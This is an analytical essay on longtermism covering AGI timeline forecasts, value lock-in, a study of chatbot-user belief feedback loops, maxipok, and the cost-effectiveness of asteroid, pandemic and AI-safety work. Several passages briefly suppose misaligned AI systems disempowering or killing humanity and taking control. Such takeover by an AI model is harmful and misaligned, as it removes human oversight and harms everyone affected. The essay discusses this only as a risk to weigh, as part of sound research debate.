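MacAskill expects such events soon because AGI may arrive soon. In August 2025, he cited forecasts from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, of a 77% chance that AGI would arrive by 2045 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2100. In late July 2026, the platform's median forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports longer timelines from a panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can do at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.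 If that happened, the median expected year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave a median year of 2047.

Specialists in AI timelines give much earlier dates, and their forecasts have recently moved earlier still. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their median dates ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a more advanced system, which would make human AI researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows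 development much.

The main reason for the change was a report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues had thought it very unlikely that AI would contribute so much by that date.

Recent AI progress supports the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, while AI experts had underestimated progress and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, for example, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize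 problem, until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The expert panel's median of 2050 therefore looks late, although forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks could still be right that automating every profession will take longer.

Whether lock-in happens in 2030 or 2050 may make only a modest difference to how much present choices influence it. If the influence of a choice fades at 1% a year, about 96% of it would remain in 2030, 79% in 2050 and 48% in 2100. At 10% a year, the figures would be about 67%, 9% and 0.06%, so timing would matter much more for changes that people quickly reverse.

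Early AGI would not guarantee early lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues define AGI more strictly than the expert panel does, and even then they allow extra time for developing AI with stable goals. Someone must then gain enough power to use it. MacAskill thinks this could happen quickly, because even a small lead could become decisive if AI speeds up its own improvement. But faster progress leaves less time to make AI systems loyal. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers. If they are right, early AGI might make permanent human control less likely and control by misaligned AI more likely.

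### Feedback between people and chatbots

Values might also become uniform without anyone taking power. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. It studies a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and learn again from what those users say. The paper suggests that this loop could make beliefs less diverse and eventually leave a population confident of something false.

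In one mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone receives a steady supply of noisy evidence. The AI combines the people's beliefs and reports the result to each of them. They treat the report as independent evidence, even though it partly repeats what they told the AI. The AI then learns from their updated beliefs, so it counts the same evidence again.

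If the AI gives each person's belief a weight *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight *λ*₂, lock-in to a false belief is certain when

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which repeated evidence is multiplied on each trip from the people to the AI and back. When this factor is above one, the repeated evidence grows exponentially and overwhelms the new evidence, which arrives at a steady rate. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above one. Qiu and colleagues note that a large group doesn't automatically exceed this threshold, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

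They also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics, which included whether population decline would be good for future generations, came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The authority summarised everyone's beliefs, and the simulated people updated their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. For example, a group that was evenly divided on the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg moved to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 200 rounds.

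Agreement formed in the simulation, but the researchers introduced no contrary evidence, so the result doesn't show whether the agreement could survive it. The same language model played every participant, which may have made agreement easier to reach than it would be among real people.

The researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured diversity by how closely related the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward all three times a new version of a model replaced an old one, although some other measures of diversity gave less clear results for one of these changes. Among the most active 1% of users, version changes were associated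 with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version of a chatbot might change what people use it for without changing what they believe. The data also cover too short a period to show whether any loss of diversity lasts.

Even in the mathematical model, lock-in is permanent only if trust in the AI stays high. If people gave the AI so little weight that the product fell below one, the old errors would fade with each exchange and new evidence would gradually correct the group's belief. The study therefore doesn't identify anything that could keep beliefs fixed for millions of years. People could switch to other AI models, lose trust in AI, or learn from experience that the AI models were wrong about something.

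The loop could still matter in the billiards-like way MacAskill describes. If chatbots made one moral view dominant for a few decades, and people built institutions able to preserve their values during that time, a temporary loss of diversity could have a permanent effect.

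## How much the end states differ in value

A present choice could determine which lasting state the world enters and still do no good if the possible states are about equally valuable. Greaves and MacAskill's recipe requires people to know which state is better, and how easy that is depends on how they describe the states.

### Broad and narrow descriptions

Many kinds of society fit the description "some civilisation exists", so that state may last for millions of years, but we can tell little from the description about how well anyone lives. We can tell much more from "a civilisation with good institutions exists", but a single coup could end that state. In the two-state formula, a narrower description usually raises *v*, the difference in value per year, but also raises the exit rates, so the difference doesn't last as long.

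Tarsney acknowledges that longtermism could fail even if civilisation is very persistent, because civilisations might shift unpredictably between good and bad conditions. The expected value of having a civilisation would then be close to zero.

Suppose a civilisation lasts a million years on average. A good year is worth 1, a bad year is worth −1, and conditions switch in either direction about once every thousand years. A civilisation that starts in good conditions then has an expected total value of only about 500 good years. After the first few thousand years, good and bad conditions are almost equally likely, so the rest of the million years adds almost nothing to the expected total.

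The result changes if good periods last longer than bad ones. If good periods average 3,000 years and bad ones still average 1,000, the civilisation spends three-quarters of its time in good conditions, and its expected value is about 500,000 good years. Preserving it is then worth a great deal, although no single good period lasts long. Tarsney's worry therefore depends on good and bad conditions being closely balanced. A reader of his paper suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum that they may not be, because good conditions might be easier to maintain than bad ones.

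### Whether survival is better than extinction

Even with such an imbalance, we would need to know which way it goes. Kruus (2025) argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we may have no idea whether the far future will be good or bad overall. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent 20 years studying experts' political and economic forecasts and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that history depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict, because knowing a future discovery now would mean having already made it. Yet well-known estimates of the value of preventing extinction assume that the average life will stay good for between 100 million and ten billion years.

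In the strong version of this doubt, every possible utopia has an equally plausible dystopia to match it. The future then has a 50% chance of being good on balance and an expected value of zero, like a coin toss to win or lose a billion dollars.

Kruus applies this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on health systems, which might reduce the risk of a pandemic that ends civilisation by 1% of its current level. One estimate puts the cost at $31 per year of life saved, assuming the future holds 10¹⁶ years of life, all of them good. If only the eight billion people alive today count, with 50 years each, there are 25,000 times fewer years to save and the cost rises to about $780,000 per year. For comparison, the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

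A good future might instead be somewhat more likely than a bad one. Kruus models this by spreading futures evenly from all good to all bad, then shifting probability towards the good half. If *p* is the probability that the future is good on balance, its expected value is *p* − ½, as a share of the value of an all-good future. To match the $100 charities on the same estimate, this share must reach 31%, so *p* must be about 81%. (Kruus gives a threshold of 50.1%, but this doesn't follow from his inputs.) If the future held a hundred times as many years of life, 50.3% would be enough.

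Even a slight tilt towards good outcomes would therefore give a vast future high expected value, and there are some reasons to expect one. Most people try to improve their own lives, and hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. One Forum commenter argues that if future people can end their lives whenever they choose, few will live lives worse than nonexistence.

This is less reassuring for animals and digital minds, which may greatly outnumber humans. A farmed animal can't choose to leave, and a digital worker might not be able to either. Kruus adds that many researchers think wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life, and that natural selection can favour painful experiences. A modest tilt towards good futures still seems more plausible than an exact balance between good and bad ones, because ignorance of the details doesn't cancel the effect of what people want, but the tilt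 is least certain for animals and digital minds.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that if a civilisation will exist either way, making it better is worthwhile even if its existence is bad overall. Kruus accepts this, but thinks such improvements may be harder to achieve and less likely to last. His doubt about the value of survival therefore gives longtermists a reason to aim at narrow states, which are usually less persistent than the broad state of survival.

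### AI takeover as a choice between occupied futures

Many longtermists want to prevent both extinction and AI takeover. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill points out that these aims need different justifications. AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. To call that outcome bad for the long term, one must judge that their civilisation would be worse than ours, not just that a civilisation is better than an empty universe.

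Sceptics about lock-in often say we can predict that extinction would leave the world empty, but nobody can judge whether one inhabited future will be better than another millions of years from now. A sceptic who held this view consistently would have no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover. MacAskill sees no strong reason to be confident in comparing human rule with AI rule while refusing to compare a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. The same problem arises with extinction, since alien or animal successors might replace humanity.

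Sceptics could answer that human societies resemble one another far more than any of them resembles a society of AI systems, so it may be possible to predict the effect of a huge difference in values but not of a small one. This position is reasonable, but sceptics who take it concede that people can sometimes compare inhabited futures. They also have to explain why the AI systems' values would not drift until the difference disappeared. MacAskill adds that futures under human control could vary greatly in value.

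In *Discussion Thread* (2025), part of a Forum debate on preventing extinction versus improving the future, Peter Wildeford also doubted that the two are as separate as people think. He noted that much of the risk of global catastrophe does not come from literal extinction.

### Maxipok and the two-group hypothesis

Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding any existential catastrophe, which includes AI takeover as well as extinction. MacAskill and Assadi argue against the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper. Forethought's summary of the paper, *Against Maxipok*, led to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

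In one thought experiment, terrorists may soon have biological weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the whole future 5% less valuable. If the future without the government is worth 100 if humanity survives, its expected value is 99. With the government, the expected value is 95. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because only the risk counts.

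The paper divides the benefit of any action into two parts. Let *P*₀ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe if nobody acts and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Let *P*₁ and *K*₁ be the same quantities if someone acts. Then

gain = (*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first part comes from the change in risk and the second from the change in the quality of a surviving future. For the world government, the two parts are 1 and −5, so the total is −4. Maxipok is reliable only if the second part is always small. It would be small if nearly all futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, and no action could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothesis Dichotomy.

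Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it so that she doesn't change her mind.

Dichotomy might also hold if value has an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach. In a "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people would live in peace, free and very happy, with nature restored and hardly any animal suffering. Few people would give this up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, so perhaps it has much of the value that any future could have.

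This argument can also count against survival. The badness of suffering seems to have no matching limit, since ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Settlers could reach roughly 10²² star systems, so the worst future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. If the worst future had a probability of more than about one in 10²², survival would be bad in expectation, and maxipok would be the wrong rule for a different reason.

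A third possibility is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any other likely use, so any future not devoted to it is almost worthless by comparison. In one survey, over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived brightness of a light rises only with the logarithm of its physical intensity, and pleasure may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided. They point out that even if the best use is vastly better, the future could be neither near-best nor near-worthless, because different groups might divide up the universe. If those who pursued the best use controlled 30% of it, the future would be about 30% as good as possible.

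A Forum commenter replied that dividing space among a huge number of groups could make surviving futures more alike. Suppose each group has a 10% chance of using its share well, independently of the others. With ten equal groups, the proportion used well could easily be anywhere from zero to 30%. With a thousand, it would almost always be between 8% and 12%. Futures would then form two clusters, with extinct ones at zero and surviving ones near 10%. This isn't enough to defend maxipok, however, because anything that raised every group's chance from 10% to 15% would make the typical surviving future 50% better.

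Other commenters thought the paper attacked a stronger claim than Bostrom had made. He offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. One of them proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which *most* lock-ins that lead away from the best futures would destroy over 90% of the future's potential value. These lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already be part of following maxipok. Another commenter argued that rival governments could agree far more easily on not ending the world than on which values to make permanent.

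The world government example shows that exceptions to maxipok are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are. The weaker version of Dichotomy may well be true, but it changes what maxipok recommends. If most comfortable, peaceful futures would still lose over 90% of the possible value, avoiding existential catastrophe would require far more than keeping humanity alive and in control.

### A narrow target

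Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for Forethought, that most futures that avoid extinction would fall far short of the best feasible future. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and they measure other futures by comparing them with a gamble between it and extinction. For example, a future is worth 30% as much as the best if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than half as much as the best, and a eutopia if it is worth more than 90% as much.

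People can easily overlook a serious moral flaw, as many societies did when they accepted slavery and the subjection of women as normal. Today, people raise tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions, and the animals' suffering may outweigh much or all of the improvement in human lives.

A rich and contented future could have similar flaws. People might treat digital minds as property, or give them so many votes that human values disappear. They might be wrong about whether only bliss matters, and so fill the universe with blissful machines that lack friendship and knowledge, or pursue friendship and knowledge that have no value in themselves. They might also leave most of space empty when they could have filled it with good lives. Many of these questions have no answer that is safe on every reasonable moral view.

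Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, in which case a serious failure on one would remove most of the value even if the others scored well. For example, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

A small example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a civilisation faces five moral questions, such as how to treat digital minds and how to divide up space, and has a 70% chance of answering each correctly. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.1. If the scores multiply, one mistake reduces the future's value to a tenth of its potential and two reduce it to a hundredth. The table compares this case with two other possibilities.

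| How the five answers combine | Expected value (best = 100%) | Chance of a mostly great future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores multiply, answers are independent | 21% | 17% |
| Scores multiply, answers are all right or all wrong | 70% | 70% |
| Scores average, answers are independent | 73% | 84% |

In the first row, the chance of answering everything correctly is 0.7⁵, or 17%. The average score on each question is 0.73, so the expected value is 0.73⁵, or 21%. The second row shows that multiplying the scores makes great futures rare only if the mistakes are largely independent. If the same habits of careful thought would help a civilisation with all five questions, its chances would be between those in the first two rows.

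How hard it is to achieve a near-best future also depends on the moral theory. Settlers could reach 20 billion galaxies, so if value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. To achieve nearly all of it, settlers would have to use almost all of those galaxies in close to the best possible way.

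Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most theories with an upper limit on value are demanding too, even though they sound less so. If the limit applies to the whole universe, including any aliens, humanity's contribution is so small that the limit makes almost no practical difference. If it applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the theory counts harm. If the theory limits only the value of good things and subtracts bad things separately, one bad use of resources for every 10²² good ones could be enough to keep the future from being mostly great.

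A wide range of futures is nearly as good as the best if the theory subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the limit to what remains. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such a theory implausible, because when good and bad are almost equal on a cosmic scale, a tiny change could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one. But rival theories have strange implications too. If value has no limit, a 0.001% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, can rank above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit it isn't obvious that so many apparently wonderful futures are worth less than half as much as the best.

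### Whether reflection would reach the target

A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers design them to fly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, examines whether future people would aim for the best futures and reach them.

There are several reasons for hope. Many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts, which advanced AI could help settle. AI could also let each person explore the equivalent of millions of years of moral argument. As people grow richer, they benefit less from extra spending on themselves, so they might devote more of their wealth to moral causes. A commenter in the maxipok debate adds that people who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, should come to agree as they share evidence.

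MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would probably not be enough. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. With better technology, a life designed for the greatest pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many desires as possible. Past moral progress often depended on mistreated people organising and protesting, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do. Great wealth also doesn't make people especially generous today. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year.

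The essay also argues that agreement is unlikely whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they exist, they may seem so strange or demanding that people who learn them refuse to act on them. If they don't, people's ideals depend on where they start and how they choose to reflect. Even two people who wanted to create as much happiness as possible might never agree on which experiences were best. This is a good argument against expecting exact agreement, but most people already agree that torture is bad and health is good. The argument is much less worrying if rough agreement is enough to reach the target.

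### Whether bargaining would reach it

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about a future in which only some people aim at what is best and bargain with everyone else. Suppose most people would be fully satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy lives. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups might also use the same resources. For example, if one group valued only bliss and another only wisdom, they could create beings with both.

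Bargaining works less well between groups that each want as much of the universe as possible for incompatible purposes. If the people with the best values controlled 10% of the resources and their rivals 90%, they might have nothing their rivals would trade galaxies for. The future would then be about 10% as good as it could be. If a few people held all the power, there might be nobody with the best values to bargain at all.

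Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless an animal lover gives up resources. If the animal lover gives in, fewer resources go to good causes, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Even a few threats carried out on a cosmic scale could outweigh much of the good in the future, especially on moral views that count suffering more heavily than happiness. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that preventing such threats could be worth large sacrifices, but they are not sure that the different groups would agree on a legal system that could prevent them.

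MacAskill once put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of what was possible, but raised his estimate to 5–10% because of the arguments about agreement and trade. The new estimate is a judgement that depends heavily on how narrow he thinks the target is.

In his introduction to the same series for Forethought, he shows what such an estimate would imply. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-worthless future this century and that, if it does, the future is worth 10% of the best on average. Eliminating the remaining 20% risk would add 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as the best would add 72%, 36 times as much. Raising the average value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

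These figures compare the sizes of the two problems, not how much progress the same effort would make on each. If a surviving future were worth 70% of the best, eliminating the risk would add 14% and perfecting surviving futures would add 24%. Prevention would then be the better choice if the same effort could eliminate twice as large a share of the risk as of the shortfall in surviving futures. MacAskill considers doubts about tractability the strongest argument against his view, and he is not confident that improving surviving futures should take priority over preventing catastrophe.

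## Whether anyone can knowingly shift the odds

To have lasting influence, people must also be able to do something now that makes a better state more likely. To show that they can, Greaves and MacAskill estimate how much good $100 does when spent on detecting asteroids, preventing pandemics or making advanced AI safe. They compare the results with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

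### Three cost estimates

Each calculation multiplies the reduction in risk that $100 buys by the expected number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of that number is at least 10²⁴. They also try a low estimate of 10¹⁸, which assumes a one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans settle the Solar System and leaves out every larger possibility. Their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ assumes ten billion people per century for a million years on Earth, with no space settlement and no digital minds.

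By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million. It had found over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide and searched 99% of the sky for those at least ten kilometres wide. One estimate assumes that an impact by one of these largest asteroids would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that a warning would cut this chance by a twentieth because people might deflect the asteroid or stockpile food. On these assumptions, each $100 spent on the survey lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in two quadrillion.

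The chance that one of the largest asteroids hits the Earth in the next hundred years is now about one in 150 million, and finding the remaining asteroids might cost another $1.2 billion. Under the same two assumptions, spending $100 on this search would lower the risk by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, less than a thousandth as much as before.

For pandemics, the estimate uses the plan that Kruus also discusses, in which spending $250 billion on stronger health systems cuts the coming century's risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1% of its current level. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who supplied these figures, estimated that risk in three ways and got answers between one in 600,000 and one in 50. Greaves and MacAskill discard the method they consider flawed, even though it would have helped their case, and average the other two to get one in 22,000. Each $100 spent then lowers the risk by about 2 ×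 10⁻¹⁶.

Experts surveyed typically put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%. The estimate uses only 0.1%, and assumes that $1 billion of carefully chosen work would remove a hundredth of that risk, or 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 would then lower the probability of catastrophe by 10⁻¹².

The table gives the expected number of lives that $100 saves or makes possible.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
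| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Spaceguard Survey up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, AI safety is the only opportunity in the table that still beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000, but it also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers have measured how many asteroids there are and what it costs to find them, so the main guesses are about what an impact would do and how much a warning would help. For pandemics, the cost comes from World Bank figures, but the estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 12,000 and the 1% reduction is a judgement. For AI, both the risk and the effect of the money are judgements. The future population is a judgement in every case, and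 relying on the larger figures is open to the charge of fanaticism because they depend on unlikely futures. The calculations also assume that preventing one catastrophe saves the whole expected future, which would be false if risk stayed high, as in Thorstad's constant-risk model.

Most of the margins are wide enough to allow for large errors. If the pandemic risk were one in 600,000, stronger health systems would still save about seven lives per $100 on the low population estimate. It matters much more whether the money reduces the risk at all. Suppose $1 billion of AI safety work would either lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points or raise it by the same amount. On the restricted estimate, it would match bednets if its chance of helping were just 50.0125%. To defeat the calculation, critics therefore have to show that nobody can tell whether the money is more likely to lower the risk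 or raise it, rather than just that its effect is uncertain.

### Efforts that backfire

Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to do harm. Friederich (2025) is more doubtful, and argues in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* that serious attempts to shape the far future are prone to backfire.

Anyone who wants to improve the far future on purpose needs reliable causes, more like a light switch, which turns on a lamp whatever the weather and whoever presses it. A pedestrian who delays a few drivers also affects the far future, but only through countless accidents that nobody can predict. Even with reliable causes, a single project usually sets off several at once, and some of them may make the far future worse.

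Research on solar geoengineering might show governments how to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might also make them less willing to cut emissions, and the particles would change rainfall as well as temperature. Each effect is fairly easy to foresee, but their net effect is hard to predict. Even a small trial could weaken the will to cut emissions, so researchers can't safely determine the net effect by experiment.

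Friederich sees the same problem in other areas. A country that reduced its nuclear arsenal might lose the ability to retaliate, and so tempt an enemy to strike first. Scientists who make viruses more dangerous to prepare for them might let one escape. People who develop advanced AI to stay ahead of less careful rivals might build it before anyone knows how to make it safe. Even publicising a neglected danger could give someone the idea of using it to do harm.

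Bednets can have harmful side effects too, but researchers can look for them. GiveWell considered whether free nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets, cause unequal treatment or take skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits.

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad gives an example of an attempt to reduce risk that may have backfired. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the AI industry more careful. The money may instead have helped build the systems they were worried about. Many longtermists have since come to doubt the company's commitment to safety, and the longtermists on its board lost their seats after a dispute in late 2023.

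These examples show that a project can increase the danger it was meant to reduce, but not that harm is generally as likely as benefit. The odds plainly differ between projects, since improving hospitals carries little of the danger that engineering new viruses does. Friederich allows that someone might tentatively expect one option to be better while still finding the reasons hard to weigh. With margins as wide as those in the table, a tentative preference can be enough to act on. But AI safety, which has the highest figure in the table, also has some of the most plausible ways to backfire, at least when the work involves building AI.

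### How rare such opportunities are

Thorstad allows that far-future effects can sometimes determine what is best. But he argues that they rarely do, because most actions have little chance of making a large and lasting difference, and because the possible benefits and harms tend to cancel out.

His evidence for the first claim comes from economists and historians who study how long the effects of past events last. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas bombed most and least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Findings of much longer-lasting effects are rare and often disputed. For example, societies that adopted the plough may still divide work more sharply between men and women than others do, and the slave trade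 may have permanently reduced trust in the African regions it hit hardest.

The second claim rests on how badly people predict the far future. The few studies of forecasts made 20 or 30 years ahead give mixed results, and Thorstad knows of none that test social forecasts over centuries. Even now, it is hard to tell whether Rome's destruction of Carthage was good or bad for the world.

He describes a way to allow for unreliable forecasts, which he takes from the economists Gabaix and Laibson. Someone starts by assuming that an action's long-run effect is probably near zero, with good and bad effects equally likely and a typical size of *u*. A forecast then puts the effect at *s*, but such forecasts are typically wrong by an amount *e*. If both the effects and the errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

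*s* / (1 + *e*²/*u*²)

Suppose $100 of AI safety work is forecast to save 100 lives, with a typical error of 100 lives. If *u* is 10 lives, the best estimate is about one life, which is 40 times as many as $100 of bednets would save. If *u* is 0.025 lives, the estimate falls to about six millionths of a life. The answer therefore depends mostly on how large an effect the person thought possible before hearing the forecast. A bell curve is also a poor fit for extinction, because a grant to prevent it will almost certainly have no effect but has a tiny chance of an enormous one. Thorstad does not claim that the curve fits every case.

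He thinks the Spaceguard Survey may be an exception to his argument because extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and Congress already knew of a workable plan. He estimates that the survey cost $7 per future life, assuming a future population of 10¹³, the smallest he considers. But this estimate leaves out the chance of an impact, which he gives as one in 6,000 per century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 per life, ten times the cost of saving a life with bednets. On his inputs, the survey is more cost-effective than bednets only if the expected future population is more than about 10¹⁴.

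Thorstad's argument is convincing for most decisions. But Greaves and MacAskill make their case only for the most important decisions, such as how to spend unrestricted money or which career to choose, and people making those decisions can look for the exceptions. The recovery of bombed cities is also weak evidence about extinction, because it depends on people elsewhere surviving to rebuild them. It is stronger evidence that attempts to make a new law or moral view last will fail. Institutions run by loyal AI systems might break the historical pattern, but then we couldn't learn from history how to influence them.

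### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without any idea that science and industry would matter far more. People today may be equally unaware of what matters most.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that overlooking a possibility is much like not knowing any other fact. A decision can be reasonable given what people know, even if they would choose differently once they knew more. People can also add a catch-all possibility to their calculations to represent everything they have not thought of. And if the best option is one that nobody has yet imagined, that does not make the known options any worse.

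It is hard to decide how good or bad the catch-all would be. Suppose a donor thinks that a grant's effects, including the unforeseen ones, could reasonably be worth anything from minus 1,000 lives to plus 2,000. She can't treat the unknown part as zero, because she has reasons to expect both unforeseen harms and unforeseen benefits and no good way to weigh them. If the grant would also certainly save one life, the range becomes minus 999 to plus 2,001, and she still can't say whether making the grant is better than not making it. If she knew that the other good and bad effects balanced exactly, saving that one life would make the grant worthwhile.

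A single new consideration can change the answer. For example, someone who had never considered that another civilisation might replace humanity could greatly overestimate the value of preventing extinction.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that people may need to use a range of probabilities, but doubt that any reasonable range would undermine their argument. They calculate that AI safety would save only 0.001 lives per $100 if the expected population were 10¹⁴, the chance of catastrophe were 0.001%, and $1 billion could remove 0.001% of that risk. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the benefit might be small, but it doesn't address the worry that the range includes large harms.

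The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni has developed this worry into an argument that we have no justified way to rank any two actions by their total effect on everyone. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for replies, which attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026).

Elliott Thornley's winning essay argues that people can rule out some options even without precise probabilities. Suppose two theories of the future are both reasonable. Option A would save four lives on either theory, option B would save ten on the first and none on the second, and option C would do the reverse. Tossing a coin between B and C saves five lives in expectation on both theories, so A is a mistake whichever theory is right. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, found the argument neat but thought that being best on one theory was very weak support for an option, since it might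 be terrible on another. For example, one reasonable theory might favour working for a relatively responsible AI company, while another might favour leaving to campaign for a pause.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposes replacing a yes-or-no verdict with a degree of support, for instance by comparing the midpoints of two options' ranges. The midpoint of the donor's range is plus 500 lives, so this rule would lean towards making the grant. Clifton objects that the edges of such ranges are too vague for people to locate the midpoint.

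The other second-placed essay defends "bracketing", which means setting aside the consequences that people can't judge and basing decisions on the rest. This may still let people make practical choices, but it may not support longtermism, because the far-future effects could be the ones set aside.

The judges, who included DiGiovanni, said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. His argument remains a serious objection to anyone who claims to know what is best for the far future. But it does not support choosing bednets over AI safety unless people also adopt a rule such as bracketing, because bednets affect the far future too. It also depends on a judgement about how wide the range of reasonable estimates is. Someone who thinks survival is clearly more likely to be good than bad, even after allowing for considerations nobody has thought of, can reasonably reject it.

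### A convenient coincidence

Greaves and MacAskill say it would be a "surprising and suspicious convergence", a phrase they credit to Lewis, if bednets were the best way to help both the present and the far future. The same suspicion can apply to longtermism. The next billion years could go in countless ways, and it would be remarkable if present-day donors could bring about one of the best by means they already know, especially if it resembled the society they already prefer.

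The argument requires only that people can make a better state more likely than a worse one, and that doing so has a higher expected benefit than distributing bednets. Avoiding extinction could meet both conditions even if most futures in which humanity survives fall far short of the best.

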